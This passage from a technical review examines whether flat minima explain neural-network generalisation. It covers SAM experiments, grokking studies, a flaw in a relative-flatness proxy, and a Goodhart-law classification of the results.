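(4/n) Σ |yᵢ| √(‖xᵢ‖² + 1)

With 30 inputs and labels of 1 or −1, this minimum is 4√31, or about 22.3. A network with four active neurons that computes the correct rule reaches it. So does a network that memorises the training set with one neuron per example and outputs zero for all but 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. In the experiment, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution generalised much worse, and its test performance began to decline after about 4,000 epochs. SAM also failed to generalise when softplus, a smooth function, replaced ReLU, although the paper does not prove that equally flat memorising solutions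 exist for softplus networks.

With simplified layer normalisation, memorising and generalising solutions can again reach the same minimum sharpness, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. The sharpness of the final network therefore cannot explain this result. Something about the path SAM takes during training must favour the generalising solution, but Wen and colleagues do not know what. These results concern one artificial task and very small networks, but they are enough to rule out a general theorem that the flattest solutions generalise.

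### Flatness through overconfidence

In language models, SAM can reduce sharpness but make predictions worse. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, trained transformers on C4, a large collection of web text, using the standard optimiser AdamW with and without SAM. In models of 24 to 118 million parameters, SAM gave a higher validation loss than AdamW alone after the same number of steps, even though each step took twice as much computation. The best value of ρ was zero, which is the same as not using SAM.

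Singh and colleagues traced the problem to the two parts of the Hessian. With cross-entropy, the Gauss-Newton part for each prediction contains the matrix

diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where p lists the predicted probabilities. This matrix shrinks towards zero as the model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, whether or not that answer is right. SAM can therefore lower sharpness by making the model overconfident. Reducing the remaining part, which contains the second derivatives of the outputs, is more likely to make the function itself better behaved.

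One study split the gradient of SAM's sharpness penalty into two parts to see which one SAM mainly acts on. One part works through the output probabilities, and so through the model's confidence, while the other works through the function the network computes. The two parts were of similar size for most of training in vision transformers, but in language models the first was far larger. They also usually opposed each other, so reducing sharpness through confidence tended to work against making the function better behaved.

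Their remedy, Functional-SAM, takes the derivatives of the outputs from the uphill point but the errors from the current weights. In the one-neuron example, the current error is 0.1 and the derivatives at the uphill point are 10 for a and 0.16 for w. The Functional-SAM gradient is 1 for a and 0.016 for w, compared with 6 and 0.096 under SAM. Singh and colleagues also tried preconditioning, which scales the uphill move for each weight in the same way that AdamW scales its updates. The table shows the results for the model with 24 million parameters.

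| Method | Validation loss | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM had the lowest eigenvalue and the worst loss. Ranking by the trace orders the other three methods correctly but still puts SAM ahead of AdamW. Functional-SAM with preconditioning had the best loss at every size tested, including 2.61 against 2.63 for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. It brought similar gains in ReLU networks.

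This remedy's success supports the explanation, though preconditioning alone gave about half of the improvement over AdamW in the table. The comparison also uses equal numbers of steps, although Functional-SAM needs two gradients per step. The models saw each batch of text only once, so their lower validation loss is not evidence of a smaller generalisation gap.

### Is flatness necessary for grokking?

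In grokking, a network fits its training data before it generalises, so researchers can check which of its properties change at each stage. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer transformer on modular arithmetic, for example adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a prime. They tracked relative flatness, a measure that is larger for sharper minima. Relative flatness stayed high while the network memorised and dropped steeply when validation accuracy began to rise. The features in the network's last hidden layer began to cluster by class while it was still memorising.

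To test whether either property matters, Han and colleagues changed them on purpose. Preventing the features from clustering did not reduce a residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. For flatness, they minimised

cross-entropy − λκ,

where κ is the relative flatness measure and the minus sign rewards sharpness. With this term, validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at about 60%, compared with 78% without it. On 100 classes of ImageNet, it was about 38% instead of 43%. When they removed the term partway through training, accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-10, κ fell from 2,210 just before the removal to 1.9 at the end. They saw a similar delay when they fine-tuned small language models to classify the sentiment of film reviews.

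The paper's title calls flatness necessary, but the abstract says only that it is "potentially necessary". The experiments support the more cautious wording, because they show that this way of rewarding sharpness harms generalisation but don't rule out sharp networks that generalise. The added term also rewards uncertain predictions, so it works directly against cross-entropy, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. After removing the term, they used standard regularisation to help the network recover, so the recovery doesn't isolate the effect of flatness either.

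Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested the opposite intervention, making grokking networks flatter. He trained transformers with one or two layers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113, with weight decay, SAM, both or neither. He counted a run as generalising if training and validation accuracy both passed 99%.

- With neither method, 0 of 20 runs generalised.
- With SAM alone, 0 of 180 runs generalised.
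- With weight decay, 198 of 200 runs generalised. SAM was also on in 180 of these.

The SAM-only networks were by far the flattest on average. The next table shows the one-layer networks for addition modulo 97, averaged over repeated runs. It includes the ρ that gave the lowest eigenvalue with SAM alone and the ρ that gave the fastest grokking with weight decay.

| Training | Validation accuracy | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Relative flatness, as Han and colleagues compute it | Epochs until generalisation |
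|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 26% | 0.0017 | 27 | never |
| SAM, ρ = 1.25 | 34% | 0.00001 | 0.06 | never |
| Weight decay | 99.9% | 0.16 | 15 | 11,169 |
| SAM, ρ = 1, and weight decay | 100% | 0.73 | 741 | 2,798 |

Low sharpness by the usual measures was therefore not sufficient for generalisation here. The last row also suggests that it is not necessary, since the networks that generalised soonest were much sharper than those that only memorised. But overconfidence may explain part of this, because nothing keeps the outputs small without weight decay. Harwani raises this objection to the relative flatness measure, and it applies equally to the largest eigenvalue. The results therefore cannot exclude a role for a kind of flatness that does not depend on confidence.

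### Memorising and generalising networks with the same trace

Harwani's theoretical example avoids the problem of confidence, because it uses squared loss and compares two networks with identical outputs on the training data. It uses the same task as Wen and colleagues, in which each input coordinate is 1 or −1 and the label is the product of the first two.

The memorising network has one neuron per training example. For example i, the neuron's incoming weights are r·xᵢ, its bias is −r(d − 1) and its outgoing weight is yᵢ/r, where r > 0 sets the scale. On its own example, the neuron's pre-activation is rd − r(d − 1) = r, so it contributes yᵢ to the output. Any other input differs in at least one place, which lowers the pre-activation to −r or less, so the neuron outputs zero. The network therefore outputs the correct label on every training example and zero on every other input.

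The smallest generalising network has four neurons, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs. A neuron that detects the signs z₁ and z₂ has incoming weights rz₁ and rz₂ for the first two inputs and zero for the rest. Its bias is −r, and its outgoing weight is z₁z₂/r. For every possible input, exactly one neuron is on, again with a pre-activation of r, and the output is correct.

In both networks, each training example activates one neuron by the same amount, so the trace of the Hessian is the same:

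r² + (d + 1)/r²

The norms are very different because the memorising network needs many neurons with large weights and biases. The comparison below uses 30 inputs, 100 training examples and r = 1.

| | Memorising network | Generalising network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 100 | 4 |
| Hessian trace | 32 | 32 |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 87,200 | 16 |
| The same sum after the best rescaling | about 5,900 | about 14 |
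| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.32 | at least 1 |

Weight decay therefore strongly favours the generalising network, but the trace doesn't distinguish the two, and the largest eigenvalue favours the memorising network because it is smaller there. The memorising network's 100 examples depend on separate neurons, so each adds curvature in a different direction. In the generalising network, at least 25 examples depend on the same neuron, so their curvatures add up.

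Harwani also proposes a reason why SAM speeds up grokking when combined with weight decay. In an approximate analysis, SAM behaves as if a curvature of λ were λ(1 + γλ), where γ grows with ρ. With a step size η of 5, the stability limit 2/η is 0.4, so gradient descent can stay at the memorising network, whose eigenvalue is 0.32. With γ = 1, SAM behaves as if that eigenvalue were 0.42, which is above the limit, so it leaves. Once r is below about 2.4, shrinking it further makes the memorising network sharper, so weight decay can push the network into the range where SAM escapes but gradient descent does not.

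This explains how SAM could leave a memorising solution earlier, but not why it should then find a generalising one. At the same scale r, the generalising network has the larger eigenvalue, so by the same rule SAM would leave that solution too. Even ordinary gradient descent would leave it with a step size of 5. The preference for the generalising solution therefore has to come from weight decay, which fits the experiments, where SAM never produced grokking without weight decay.

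The largest speed-up in the experiments, measured in epochs, was 3.99-fold, for the one-layer network in the earlier table. SAM computes twice as many gradients per step as weight decay alone, so it reduced computation only about twofold. In two-layer networks, the speed-up was at most 2.0-fold, so SAM did not reduce computation. SAM also sped up training on image and text tasks, but there Harwani could not separate weight decay from other possible causes of generalisation.

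### A measure that changes when the network does not

The dispute also depends on how Han and colleagues computed relative flatness. The exact quantity is expensive in large networks, so they used an upper bound for the last layer. For a single example, it is

‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · (1 − Σ pⱼ²)

Here W is the classifier matrix, which maps the last hidden features φ to one raw output per class, and pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j.

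Opazo pointed out in September 2026 that this stand-in depends on more than the function the network computes. Each row of W belongs to one class, so adding the same vector to every row shifts all the raw outputs by the same amount. The softmax function, which turns these outputs into probabilities, depends only on their differences. The predictions and the exact relative flatness stay the same, but the stand-in can become arbitrarily large.

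Suppose a classifier has two classes, a single feature equal to 1, and rows 1 and −1. The predicted probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12, and ‖W‖² is 2, so the stand-in is 2 × 0.21 = 0.42. Adding 10 to both rows makes them 11 and 9. The probabilities don't change, but ‖W‖² rises to 202 and the stand-in to 42.4. The exact relative flatness is 0.42 in both cases.

This affects training because the gradient of the stand-in has one term proportional to W and another that pushes the predictions towards uncertainty. The strength of the second term is proportional to ‖W‖², so adding 10 to both rows makes it 101 times as strong. The same penalty therefore changes two models that make identical predictions in different ways. Opazo proved that, with three or more classes, adjusting λ cannot in general compensate for this.

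Subtracting the average row of W from every row before computing the measure fixes this problem. In the example, it turns 11 and 9 back into 1 and −1. All classifiers that differ only by a common vector then have the same value and the same change in predictions. The repaired measure is the smallest value that the original can take over all such shifts, so it is still an upper bound. The bound is loose, however. In networks trained on modular addition, it is more than 100 times the exact relative flatness.

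Opazo tested this on 45 pairs of networks for arithmetic and image tasks. The two networks in each pair made the same predictions, but a common vector had made the original measure 100 times as large in one of them. After one training step with the original measure, the predictions differed in every pair. In the five residual networks trained end to end, at least one predicted probability changed from nearly 0 to nearly 1. With the repaired measure, the predictions in each pair still matched up to rounding error.

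A 100-fold difference is far larger than ordinary training produces. In five normally trained residual networks, the original measure started only 10–12% above the repaired one, and weight decay narrowed the gap. But rewarding sharpness can widen it, because each step then multiplies the average row by a factor greater than one. In five runs where Opazo limited the repaired measure but not the average row, the average row began to grow out of control by epoch 4.

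Opazo's longer runs confirm part of what Han and colleagues reported. Rewarding sharpness with the original measure lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average, and accuracy recovered after the term was removed and the optimiser settings changed as planned. But the runs did not consistently reproduce grokking. Three of the five memorised the training data but were less than ten points behind on the test set, and the other two fell further behind without having memorised the training data. With the repaired measure, only one or two runs in five, depending on the version, both memorised the training data and fell that far behind. It therefore remains open whether exact relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

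### Which of these are Goodhart failures?

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

In a causal failure, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure does not change the goal. Harwani's SAM-only runs fit this description, as does SAM with large batches, which lowered the largest eigenvalue without improving accuracy. Similarly, SAM in language models lowered sharpness mainly by raising confidence, which bypasses whatever connects flatness to better predictions.

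An extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds over the usual range of a measure breaks down at its extremes. The ReLU networks with biases that Wen and colleagues studied are the closest match. Some of the flattest networks that fit their data memorise every example, and test performance declined as SAM training continued. Kaur and colleagues' dropout results show the same pattern, but very high dropout could have reduced accuracy for reasons unrelated to sharpness.

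Regressional failure arises because a measure is partly noise. The flattest of many trained networks will be flat partly by luck, so it will probably generalise less well than the correlation suggests. None of these training experiments tests for this risk, which arises when choosing between finished networks. Adversarial failure requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. None of the results fits this kind, not even the overconfident language models, because an optimiser following a gradient has no competing goal.

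Several of these results are not Goodhart failures. In the networks with layer normalisation, in Harwani's runs with weight decay and in the reinforcement-learning trial, training with SAM was associated with better or faster results, though flatness may not have been the reason. Han and colleagues pushed the measure in the unfavourable direction, so their experiments do not test optimising for flatness. Opazo's main finding is a more basic defect, that the stand-in gives different values to identical predictors even before any training on it. Only the runaway growth of the average row resembles a causal failure, because training can raise the stand-in for sharpness without changing the exact relative flatness.
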